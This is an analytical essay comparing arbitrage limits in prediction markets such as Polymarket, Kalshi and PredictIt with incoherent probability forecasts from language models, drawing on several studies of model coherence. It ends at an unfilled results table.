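The 2024 US presidential election was the most heavily traded event in Gebele and Matthes's data, with $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Even so, the two venues' prices for Donald Trump differed by an average of about 3 cents before election night, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. But the contracts were not identical, since Polymarket's paid if the major news networks called the race for Trump and Kalshi's paid if he was inaugurated.

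How large a gap can such a difference justify? Let $A$ be the event that the first contract pays and $B$ the event that the second pays. The cases in which both pay cancel out, so

$$P(A)-P(B)=P(A\text{ but not }B)-P(B\text{ but not }A).$$

Coherent prices can therefore differ by at most the probability that the contracts resolve differently. A Polymarket price 7 cents above Kalshi's would make sense only if there was at least a 7% chance that the networks would call the race for Trump and he would not take office. A higher price on Kalshi would be even harder to defend, because it would require some chance that he would take office without the networks calling the race for him.

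A trader who treats such contracts as identical can lose both bets. Suppose Polymarket's price is higher, so the trader buys Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket. If the networks call the race for Trump but he is never inaugurated, neither contract pays. Even a 2% chance of this would cost the trader an average of 2 cents per pair, most of a 3-cent gap. Part of the gap may therefore be compensation for this risk.

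Differences in wording are easy to miss. Gebele and Matthes's software and their human annotator both wrongly treated the New York temperature contracts as equivalent, although the contracts use readings from two different weather stations. Venues can also have different procedures for deciding outcomes. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Two players were declared winners, but Polymarket could mark only one as the winner. Another venue could reasonably have chosen the other player or split the payment.

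### Contradictions within one exchange

An exchange that lists all the candidates in an election uses the same rules and settlement date for each, so traders don't have to worry about mismatched wording or the failure of a second exchange. If exactly one candidate can win and the list is complete, the Yes prices should add up to $1. Whether traders can push the total back to $1 when it drifts depends on the exchange's rules.

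*Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* (Stershic and Gujral, 2020) compares two exchanges that universities ran for research, PredictIt and the smaller Iowa Electronic Markets. On April 6, 2016, PredictIt traders were offering a total of $1.21 for one contract on each of eight presidential candidates. Someone who sold all eight would have to pay out at most $1, leaving a sure profit of 21 cents before fees.

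PredictIt, however, charged 10% of the profit on each successful contract without deducting the loss on the unsuccessful one. With $S$ for the sum of the prices and $m$ for the lowest price, both in dollars, the guaranteed profit from selling one of each was

$$0.9S+0.1m-1.$$

For the eight candidates, that left 9.1 cents, or 13 cents with the best mix of quantities. PredictIt also limited each position to $850, so nobody could earn more than about $113 from the contradiction. If the cheapest contract costs 1 cent, the formula gives a profit only when the prices add up to more than $1.11. Prices could therefore imply a total probability of 110% without giving anyone a reason to correct them.

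In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, the prices added up to more than $1.20 on 433 of 782 days. This never happened on the Iowa exchange in 707 days. Iowa charged no fee on profits, and traders could sell a complete set of contracts back to the exchange, recover their money and repeat the trade. In PredictIt's 2020 presidential market, the prices added up to more than $1.10 on 289 of 462 days, but the profit available from the mispricing after the fee exceeded 5 cents on only 28 days and never reached 10 cents.

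Apart from the fee, the markets differed in how many contracts they listed. For the 2016 Republican nomination, PredictIt listed 21 candidates, while Iowa listed four and one contract covering everyone else. PredictIt's lowest price was 1 cent, so fifteen candidates with almost no chance could add 15 cents to the sum of the prices.

PredictIt also made traders set aside money for each contract separately until October 2015, even though only one candidate could win. To sell contracts on all 21 candidates, a trader had to tie up about $20 for each complete set. At 5% a year, tying up that money for twelve months cost about $1, so prices adding up to $1.95 could persist even without a fee. PredictIt then began requiring only enough money to cover the worst possible outcome. Stershic and Gujral estimate that the available profit fell by about 55 cents per set, after allowing for the number of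 candidates and the volume of trading. Other things may have changed at the same time, but prices moved as we would expect if tying up money had kept them too high.

Profits from contradictions in PredictIt's prices were somewhat larger on days with heavier trading, perhaps because inexperienced traders were arriving while the site's position limits held back those who knew how to correct the prices.

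Contradictions seem at first to have been even more widespread on Polymarket. Saguillo and colleagues studied 17,218 yes-or-no questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. In 7,051 of them, the prices of Yes and No appeared at some point to offer a sure profit. So did the prices in 662 of 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million in total from these opportunities, of which $2 million went to one account.

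These figures come from completed trades, which do not always show the prices available at a given moment. Suppose Yes trades at 40 cents at noon, the news improves, and No trades at 45 cents an hour later. Adding the two prices gives 85 cents, although the real total may have been $1 throughout. Saguillo and colleagues carried old prices forward for up to two and a half hours and then set them to zero, which can make a quiet market look much too cheap. They also counted a trader's purchases over up to about an hour as one arbitrage, so part of the $40 million may be profit from price movements the trader could not be sure of in advance.

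In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) used live offers to buy and sell instead. They recorded more than 75 million snapshots from 173 basketball games and found only seven usable contradictions between the two sides of the same contract. The median contradiction lasted 3.6 seconds. Each round of data collection took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they could not measure these durations precisely and would have missed many shorter contradictions.

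Polymarket's software does much to keep Yes and No prices consistent. If someone offers to buy Yes at 40 cents, the exchange automatically shows an offer to sell No at 60 cents, so an ordinary order cannot make the two sides inconsistent for long. The software does not link separate contracts in this way. A team that wins by at least two points must also win the game, so a contract on the two-point win should never cost more than a contract on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 breaches of rules like this, mostly in the final minutes of play. The median breach during a game lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%. In 77% of the breaches, a trader could not invest $100. The average quantity available was about fifteen pairs of contracts, enough for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

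Rothschild and Pennock had seen similar failures on Intrade when news arrived quickly. Just after the polls closed in the 2012 New Hampshire primary, buying one contract on each candidate to finish second briefly cost 59 cents. The price had dropped for the candidate who was falling behind but had not yet risen for the one moving ahead.

Basketball contracts are also easy to correct because they resolve within hours. At 5% annual interest, waiting three hours for $1 costs less than 0.002 cents, and traders can use the same money again in the next game. Traders closing a gap between two venues may have to leave money on both for months. PredictIt's contradictions lasted because its fee removed the profit from correcting them. Basketball games and elections also attract different traders, so the studies do not show how much of the difference each cause explains.

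### Did less consistent markets forecast worse?

There is little direct evidence on whether contradictions make a prediction market's forecasts less accurate. Stershic and Gujral suspected that they did on PredictIt, but did not score its forecasts against the results. They noted in 2020 that nobody had tested how well prediction markets perform when large contradictions persist. They also describe laboratory markets that Forsythe, Rietz and Ross studied in 1999, where contradictions were larger and lasted longer than in real election markets and prices were very inaccurate. Forsythe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such contradictions generally had little or no effect on market efficiency.

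A single election result cannot show which of two markets is more accurate. On August 16, 2012, an Obama contract cost about 57 cents on Intrade, while traders on Betfair would pay 63 cents for one. Obama won, so Betfair had the better Brier score for that day, 0.135 compared with Intrade's 0.186. If Romney had won, Intrade would have had the better score. Rothschild and Pennock judged that both markets "function well on balance", but they did not compare the markets' accuracy over many events.

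*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compares calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, but warns that the two venues differ in regulation, fees and position limits, and that the data cannot separate the effects of these differences. The same problem would affect a comparison of PredictIt with Iowa. PredictIt's fee and position limit helped contradictions persist, but they also reduced what a well-informed trader could earn by correcting a price that was simply wrong. If PredictIt's forecasts were worse, those rules could have caused both the contradictions and the worse forecasts.

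## What could force an AI's contradictory forecasts to be corrected?

Arbitrage pushes contradictory market prices together, but someone who gets a probability of 0.55 from a chatbot in one session and 0.65 for the same event in another has nothing to buy or sell, so both answers stay as they were.

The theory of the limits of arbitrage is about prices, so applying it to forecasts that nobody trades is an inference. Traders remove a contradiction between prices when the profit exceeds the cost. Without a profit, even a contradiction that is easy to remove can last, unless somebody has another reason to remove it and the means to do so. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes part of this argument. It treats a language model's answers as prices and argues that ordinary training leaves contradictions between them in place. Comparing the obstacles to correcting forecasts with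 the capital, fees and risks that limit real traders is a further analogy that needs testing.

### Who could correct the forecasts?

People or programs will correct an AI's contradictory forecasts only if they have both forecasts, gain something from correcting them, and can change the model that produced them. Most people and programs that use AI forecasts don't meet all three conditions. An arbitrageur in a market meets the equivalent conditions, because trading on contradictory prices earns a profit and moves the prices.

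| Possible corrector | Has both answers? | Gains from the correction? | Can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bettor who trades on the forecasts | Only after asking both questions | Perhaps better trades | No |
| A user who compares answers | Rarely | Perhaps a better decision | No |
| The model's developer | Yes, for any questions they choose | Only if customers or evaluators care | Yes |
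| A program that combines forecasts | Yes, for the answers it collects | Perhaps a more accurate final forecast | No |

Suppose an AI gives a bettor two probabilities for the same event, 0.55 and 0.65, while the price on Kalshi is 60 cents. The first is a reason to sell and the second is a reason to buy. Doing both leaves the bettor with no position and about 1.7 cents per contract in fees on each trade. To make money, the bettor has to know which answer is more accurate than the market price, and the contradiction does not reveal that. A bettor who finds out has little reason to tell the developer, because the information is worth more while other traders lack it.

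Market discipline would return if an AI system quoted prices itself. A trading program that offered to sell at 55 cents on one exchange and buy at 65 cents on another would lose 10 cents to anyone who accepted both offers. Its owner would soon have to fix it or switch it off.

Ordinary users rarely see both of the forecasts that contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session because a deployed model gets questions from different people who share no context. One person may ask for the chance that a bill passes and another for the chance that it fails, and neither can tell that the answers add up to 1.2 instead of 1. A user who does notice can average the answers or ask the model to reconcile them, but the model will still give the next user the same contradictory answers.

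Developers are in the best position to correct contradictory forecasts. Andrews proposes that they generate events with known logical relationships, ask the model about each one, and use the arbitrage profit as an evaluation score or as a penalty in training. Andrews also suggests putting the same problem in several wordings and penalising differences between the answers. But developers may lack a motive to do this, since a contradiction does them no harm until it affects sales, test results or something else they care about.

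Dragonevskiy gives a simple case in which ordinary training doesn't remove the contradictions. Two authors write equal amounts of text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that imitates these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. Each answer correctly reflects the texts in that style, and nothing in the training compares the two answers. More data or a larger model would make the imitation more exact, but the gap would still be 0.2, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.10.

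Dragonevskiy argues that once people are using the model, the wording of a question carries no evidence about the claim, because users can word it however they like. This responds to the objection that the model is rational to take style into account, since style is evidence about who wrote a text. The argument is convincing when questions differ in language or format, but less so when a user mentions feeling optimistic about a stock, because the user may know something.

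The example also covers only imitation, and developers can then reward a model for accurate forecasts. This should reduce contradictions indirectly, because at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong, and Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which it did. But small errors are hard to detect from outcomes. If the true chance of an event is 0.6, a forecast of 0.65 has an expected Brier score only 0.0025 worse than the correct forecast. A developer would need about 1,500 independent questions with an error of this size before the average difference was twice its standard error. If the model gives the same event a probability of 0.55 in one answer and 0.65 in another, those two answers are enough to show the contradiction.

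Owners of programs that combine forecasts have a clearer motive to correct contradictions, because they usually want accuracy. Andrews mentions a system by Alur and colleagues in which a supervising AI agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. Such a program can correct only the answers it collects. The underlying model does not change, so anyone who asks the model directly can still get the original contradiction.

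### Which limits of arbitrage carry over?

Limited attention and the cost of searching can leave contradictions uncorrected in an AI's forecasts, as they can in markets. Among 1,000 questions there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, any of which might contain a contradiction. Trading profits determine how much traders search in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but the search for an AI's contradictions depends on how much its developer chooses to spend. Developers can write pairs of related questions themselves, which gives them an advantage over traders, who have to find them.

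Like the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on Trump, two questions from users can look alike but have different correct answers. A program that forced an AI's forecasts on them to agree could make an accurate forecast worse. There is much less doubt about whether two questions match when a developer writes the second as the exact opposite of the first.

A developer who finds a gap between two of an AI's answers needs only staff and computing time to correct it, not the capital that the arbitrageur needs in the German bond futures example. The developer owes nobody money if the gap widens the following week, has no interim losses to frighten investors, does not risk having to sell at a bad price, and pays no fees for trading or borrowing shares.

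Correcting a model costs money that the developer could spend on something else, but unlike a trader's cost of capital, this cost doesn't grow while an event remains unresolved. Because correction involves no trading, the developer avoids most of the limits of arbitrage, but also lacks the profit that motivates traders to look for contradictions.

### What does the comparison predict?

Trading costs should not limit the gaps between an AI's answers. In a market, if correcting a price costs traders 3 cents, a gap of 50 cents will attract plenty of them. But a chatbot could give the same event a probability of 0.2 in one session and 0.7 in another indefinitely. The only limit is the largest possible contradiction, between answers of 0 and 1, which has an arbitrage profit of 0.5.

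AI forecasts can still be as coherent as market prices, or more so. Andrews and Sarkar found an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, well below the 0.015 that corresponds to a 3-cent gap between two venues. Finding a set of AI forecasts in which gaps were common up to some trading cost but suddenly rare above it would be evidence against the prediction.

Gaps should also be larger between separate sessions than within one. Within a session, the model computes each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. Separate sessions lack that connection, and there is no trader to provide it. Consistent with this, Andrews and Sarkar found that asking all fourteen questions at once almost eliminated the incoherence. But how language models work is enough to expect this result without any theory of arbitrage, so it only weakly supports the comparison with markets.

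The most distinctive prediction is that a longer wait for payout should let larger gaps persist in market prices but have no such effect on AI forecasts. For traders who want 5% a year and earn no interest, the wait can let a gap of up to 9.3 cents persist at two years, 21.6 cents at five years and 38.6 cents at ten. AI forecasts may also become less coherent at long range, for example because there is less evidence and the wording of the question matters more. But an effect of capital costs should also depend on interest rates. If traders' required return rose from 5% to 10%, the two-year limit would rise from 9.3 to 17.4 cents, while there would be no reason for a chatbot's answers to change.

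The similar averages that Andrews and Sarkar found at two, five and ten years fit this prediction, but their test was easy because each question concerned the return on a single day. There is little reason for a forecast of one day's return to differ much between 2027 and 2035.

### How much coherence can anyone check?

Even a developer who wanted to remove every contradiction would be limited by computation. The linear program that gives the arbitrage profit is quick to solve once someone has listed the possible outcomes, but the list can be enormous. Andrews and Sarkar divided each day's stock return into four ranges, which gives four outcomes for one day, 256 for four days, and more than a billion billion for thirty days.

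Checking the answers two at a time is much faster, but it misses contradictions that involve three or more. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, imagines a doctor who thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene is present in 60% of patients. The figures for any two genes are compatible with the doctor's theory, which requires every patient to have at least one of the two. But the theory also requires patients to have at least 2 of the three genes on average, and the studies imply an average of only 1.8. A bettor could exploit this by buying a ticket on each gene and selling a ticket on each pair that pays if the patient has at least one of the two genes. The six bets guarantee a profit of 0.20, or about 0.033 per unit of total stake.

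Deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical statements is coherent is an NP-complete problem, a result Finger credits to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988). This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Here, a solution is a probability distribution that produces all the stated numbers. If a list of $k$ probabilities has a solution, it has one that uses at most $k+1$ outcomes, which is short enough to check quickly. Finding a solution is hard because, when every stated probability is 1, the task is to decide whether all the statements can be true together, which is already a famous hard problem.

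Traders face the same difficulty. *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) considers a market in bets on any combination of events. To know that a strategy is safe, a trader must know how many of the bets they have sold could win at once. Doty gives a computer-checked proof that identifying a guaranteed profit is equivalent to a problem of this kind, which is also very hard in general.

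Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can be only partly coherent. A program can check every group of two or three related events in a long list in a reasonable time, but contradictions that appear only in larger groups can remain.

Some forecasters are coherent without doing any checking, so the computational limit doesn't apply to all of them. One example is a forecaster who is certain of one particular outcome. Another is a program that simulates 1,000 possible futures and answers every question with the share of those same futures in which the event happens. The limit applies to someone who has to check or repair probabilities that came from separate answers, as developers of language models usually do. They can remove contradictions from the relationships they check, but they can't assume that the rest of the model's answers are coherent.

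### Logical induction

Since nobody can check everything, a more modest standard is that no trader with limited computing power should be able to profit without end. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) develops this idea for the probabilities of mathematical statements. Each day, a reasoner posts its probability for each statement as a price between $0 and $1, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A slow process proves theorems, and a share in a proved statement is worth $1. Each trader's strategy must run in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

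A trader exploits a reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "logical inductor" for a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

"Logical Induction" describes a trader that compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, which is true in exactly the same cases. The trader buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in a quantity equal to the price gap. If the gap is 0.10, the trader exchanges 0.10 shares and earns $0.01 that day. A logical inductor cannot allow this trader unlimited profit, so the gap cannot stay at 0.10 forever. It could still last a million days before closing, because the trader would earn only $10,000.

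A logical inductor's probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the standard for logical induction, but they describe theirs as impractical and can say little about how quickly its prices improve. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as extremely slow and as running a prediction market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part.

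Even this slow correction depends on a reasoner that adjusts its prices every day in response to the traders. A language model's parameters do not change until its developer trains it again, so a million conversations alone do not make its answers more coherent.

### Does it matter that a stated probability is not an offer to bet?

A chatbot can state a probability without having to bet on it, unlike a trader who posts a price in a market. If the chatbot would use a different number to make decisions, a Dutch book against its stated probabilities may not show anything about how it would behave.

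*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. Models received information about patients and gave the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate session, they chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The tests covered four medical tasks and three models from 2025, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

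If a model's stated probability sums up everything it uses to decide, then its decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once the probability is known. The decision did add information in all sixteen combinations of model and task, but for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it reduced the prediction error by an average of only about 5 to 6%, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models' choices also tended to change in a sensible direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception. The stated probabilities are therefore an imperfect but useful guide to what these models do.

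Yamin and colleagues also found that models that did well on these tests were not necessarily the most coherent. A model can act consistently on probabilities that contradict one another, so evidence that it acts on its probabilities does not show that they are coherent.

The better reply to the objection is that people act on the model's forecasts, whatever the model would do. Someone who will buy travel insurance if the chance of a strike is above 0.6 will buy it after a forecast of 0.65 but not after one of 0.55. A contradiction is therefore a fault in the forecasts people receive, but this doesn't imply that the model would lose money as a trader.

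### A forecast that nobody can exploit may still be wrong

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes efficient prices from inexploitable ones in a passage from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), quoted in Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018). A price is efficient if it is neither too high nor too low given anything you could know, and inexploitable if you can't make money when it is wrong. House prices can be inexploitable without being efficient, because nobody can sell an overpriced house short. Palm's shares were in much the same position in March 2000.

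A steady price in a busy market is some evidence that the price is about right, if well-informed people were free to bet against it. Nobody can trade against a chatbot's forecasts, which makes them inexploitable but gives no reason to believe them. Even a forecast that the chatbot keeps repeating hasn't been tested this way.

A lasting gap between market prices suggests that closing it would be expensive or risky. But a chatbot's contradiction may last even if its developer could correct it cheaply and safely, simply because the developer never looked for it or had no reason to care.

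## Why does one model give the same event different probabilities?

A model may give the same event different probabilities because it generates its words partly at random, or because its answers depend on details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the event. It may also do so because it answers each question without access to the others, or because its training never rewarded it for giving the same answer in different contexts. Weak incentives can explain why nobody corrects these contradictions, but not where they come from.

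### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar looked for causes by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. They tested GPT-OSS-120B on 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 trading dates) between August and December 2025, after the model's release. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and left out the company's name. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divided the possible returns into four ranges. The model gave the probability that the next day's return would fall within some combination of these ranges, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". Fourteen combinations include at least one range but not all four, and the model answered the question about each in a separate session.

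The average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit of total stake, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. On average, then, changing each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made the forecasts coherent. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Errors this small would hardly affect decisions, but they give a baseline for the other experiments.

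In the especially incoherent set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar published, the three conflicting probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and miscounted in at least one session, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

Two of the experiments fit this explanation. Incoherence fell significantly when the prompt supplied the counts, and rose sharply when the prompt required the model to count the returns itself and then adjust the result using its own judgement. The model may have counted differently in separate sessions, or adjusted the same counts by different amounts.

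### How much of this is randomness?

Andrews and Sarkar used a different random seed for each of five runs and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1. GPT-OSS-120B still gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. From this and the modest effect of averaging, they conclude that randomness is not the main cause of the incoherence.

Occasional slips could still matter. Suppose a model answers 0.5 for both A and not-A in four runs, but 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A in a fifth. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 in the fifth run and zero in the others, for an average of 0.01. Averaging the answers first gives 0.5 and 0.52, which still yields a profit of 0.01, because averaging cancels only errors that go in opposite directions. If 5% of questions get varying answers, independently of one another, about half of all sets of fourteen will contain at least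 one such question. Slips could therefore account for a good part of the small baseline figure. Recalculating the profit from the most common answer to each question would show how much they contribute.

More direct evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked in separate requests whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. This was about five times the 0.013 gap that the researchers estimated, from repeated requests, would result from randomness alone. Averaging the repeats lowered the gap only to 0.063. The questions were about classification, however, not forecasting.

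An earlier theory gives random sampling a larger role. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models' answers broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths proposed that the answers come from coherent beliefs and that the contradictions arise when the model turns those beliefs into numbers.

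Their account borrows the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. A forecaster whose underlying belief in an event is $\theta$ imagines $N$ cases and counts those in which the event happens. The forecaster then adds $\beta$ further cases in which it happens and $\beta$ in which it does not, as a precaution against relying on a small sample. The average answer is

$$\text{average answer}=\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

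With ten imagined cases and $\beta=1$, this pulls every answer towards 0.5. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". These are coherent because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. But the average answers are 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, and the first two add up to 0.583. Repeating the questions would remove the sampling noise but not this contradiction, so the theory can explain stable contradictions as well as random ones.

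GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit the theory well. With ten imagined cases, answers to a question with even odds would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs, and 95% of them would not be identical. Drawing many more cases would make the answers steadier but would also weaken the pull towards 0.5. Even in the 2024 experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased incoherence only slightly.

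The theory also implies that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1 on average, because the pull raises one as much as it lowers the other. Jev's answers to such pairs added up to 1.054 on average. The separate probabilities of the three labels added up to 1.14, and the theory does predict a total above 1 in that case.

### Headlines, coffee and phone batteries

Extra information about a stock made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Naming the company increased the arbitrage profit a little, and adding a news headline about it increased the profit a lot. A headline may well improve a forecast, but with separate sessions the model has to estimate the effect of the news fourteen times, and its estimates may differ.

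Andrews and Sarkar also added notes that should not affect the forecast. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, some by roughly a factor of ten. The largest increases came from two notes, one in which the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%", and another in which the user felt "really optimistic". Incoherence also rose when the user mentioned fear about the stock, savings in the company, coffee that morning, or a phone battery at 70%.

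A mention of 70% can make a model's answers contradict each other if it moves every answer towards 0.7. Suppose the model would have given 0.3 for A and 0.7 for not-A, and the mention moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which allow an arbitrage profit of 0.02, about ten times the baseline. The model could make this error every time, in which case asking again would not remove it.

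Every question about a stock-day came with the same note, so these contradictions don't come from comparing users who mentioned coffee with users who didn't. Even if optimism is evidence about a stock, a model that raises the probability of a gain because of it must lower the probability of a loss by the same amount.

Some effects of wording are hard to explain. For example, forecasts for the first day were significantly more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

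The events also matter. When the prompt showed the returns of two stocks, adding questions about combinations, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises, increased the average profit by 0.0024. This increase is larger than the baseline, but extra questions can only raise this measure. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions: four about ranges for one stock, and four about combinations of the two stocks.

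In some sets, the combinations covered every way the first stock could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other sets, each combination involved a different range, and the only requirement was that no combination be more likely than its range. The sets that required an exact sum had an average profit 0.0010 higher. A similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021. Incoherence therefore grows with the number of ways the answers have to fit together, even when the number of questions stays the same.

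The way researchers extract a probability can even reverse the direction of the error. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, pairs of questions asking whether a label applied and whether it didn't. When they measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no", the two probabilities added up to 0.74 on average instead of 1, and the model favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write down its probabilities, the average total was 1.05. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could mistake the method's bias for a bias in the model's beliefs.

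### Asking the questions together

GPT-OSS-120B was much more coherent when related questions appeared in the same prompt. Asking about an event and its opposite together significantly reduced the arbitrage profit. Pairing events without such a simple relationship increased the profit, so asking two questions at once does not by itself explain the improvement. When all fourteen questions appeared in one prompt, the remaining incoherence was about as much as rounding would produce.

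In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference with ForecastBench questions about politics, economics and technology. They tested three models on three rules of probability. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation, shared across conversations, that would keep their answers consistent.

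The models can evidently apply the rules when the earlier answers are in the conversation, but this doesn't show that they have settled beliefs. After giving an event a probability of 0.6, a model only has to subtract from 1 to get a coherent probability for its opposite. It could give the same event 0.7 in the next conversation and be just as coherent within that conversation. A better test would be to ask the full set of questions in several conversations and compare the answers between them.

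Asking questions together doesn't make every system more consistent. Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request, and the gap for opposite pairs stayed at 0.064. Jev may process each question separately even when they arrive together, but TypeSafe has not published Jev's design.

Some evidence suggests that a model may contain a more coherent set of probabilities than the one it states. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tested Gemma 2 9B on dice rolls. On a test set of 480 events, the sum of the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite differed from 1 by an average of 0.14.

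Zhu and colleagues then trained a second network on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each question inside the model. The network learned to summarise each embedding so that reversing the sign of one number in an event's summary produced the summary of the opposite event. When they converted that number into a probability, the average gap fell to 0.04, although they did not give the network the correct answers. But the new probabilities were no more accurate on the test set, and the method was designed to look for this symmetry. The result shows that researchers can extract more coherent probabilities from the model, but not that the model uses them when it answers.

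### Training never compares two contexts

Dragonevskiy's example of two authors who disagree about a claim and differ in style also shows how the size of the contradiction depends on the training texts. Suppose the author who asserts the claim writes formally with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, and the other writes formally with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. Then $\rho$ measures how strongly style reveals the author, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

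A model that sees a formal text should use Bayes' rule to work out who is writing:

$$P(\text{asserts the claim}\mid\text{formal})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

For an informal text, the same calculation gives $(1-\rho)/2$. The best predictor therefore gives the claim two probabilities that differ by $\rho$, which allows an arbitrage profit of $\rho/2$. Within each style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation still add up to 1.

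Training penalises a model more heavily if it gives the same probability in both styles. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. With $\rho=0.2$, a model that gives 0.6 for formal texts and 0.4 for informal ones has an average penalty of 0.673. Giving 0.5 every time removes the contradiction but raises the average penalty to 0.693.

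Style is evidence about who is writing, and Dragonevskiy accepts that a model is right to use it for prediction. But someone who asks how high a mountain is wants to know its height, not what an author with the same style would have written. The height is the same whether they ask in Russian or English.

This reply applies only to prompts that the developer has decided should mean the same thing. That decision is sometimes difficult, as when prompts give the model different roles, which Andrews would not treat as equivalent.

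Dragonevskiy's argument can't explain all the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found, because it predicts that a model's answers will conflict across contexts but be coherent within each one. Their fourteen questions came with the same data and instructions, yet the answers conflicted. Dragonevskiy attributes contradictions within a context to other causes, including how models process negation.

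Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, offer a proof that the probability that a language model will write a sentence can't also be the probability that the sentence is true. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the texts that could come next. If it gives any probability to other texts, "it will rain" and "it will not rain" together get less than 1, but their probabilities of being true must add up to 1. The proof does not apply directly to the numbers a model states, since it can write "60%" for one sentence and "40%" for the other.

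Asher and Bhar also criticise the way models represent "not". A model blends the word into its representation of the text like any other, whereas in logic "not" turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$. But difficulty with this word can't fully explain Qwen3.8-27B's incoherence. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text in Li and colleagues' experiment, so coherent probabilities that a given label did not apply would average 0.67. The model's tendency to answer "yes" implied an average of only 0.50 when the question used "not", and 0.43 when the question was rephrased without "not" to ask whether one of the other two labels applied.

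### Contradictions between formats in small models

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence in four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 600 small groups of related claims. Some claims were about real cities, mountains and rivers, and others were about fictional things. Dragonevskiy presented them as Russian yes-or-no questions, English true-or-false questions and numbered choices in Russian, and calculated the probabilities from the first word of each answer.

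The plan was to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. The median was far below that for every model. Dragonevskiy compared the Russian yes-or-no answers with the English true-or-false ones only afterwards, and found larger contradictions between them. The comparison is therefore worth following up, but it doesn't confirm a prediction made in advance.

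| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit between the two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
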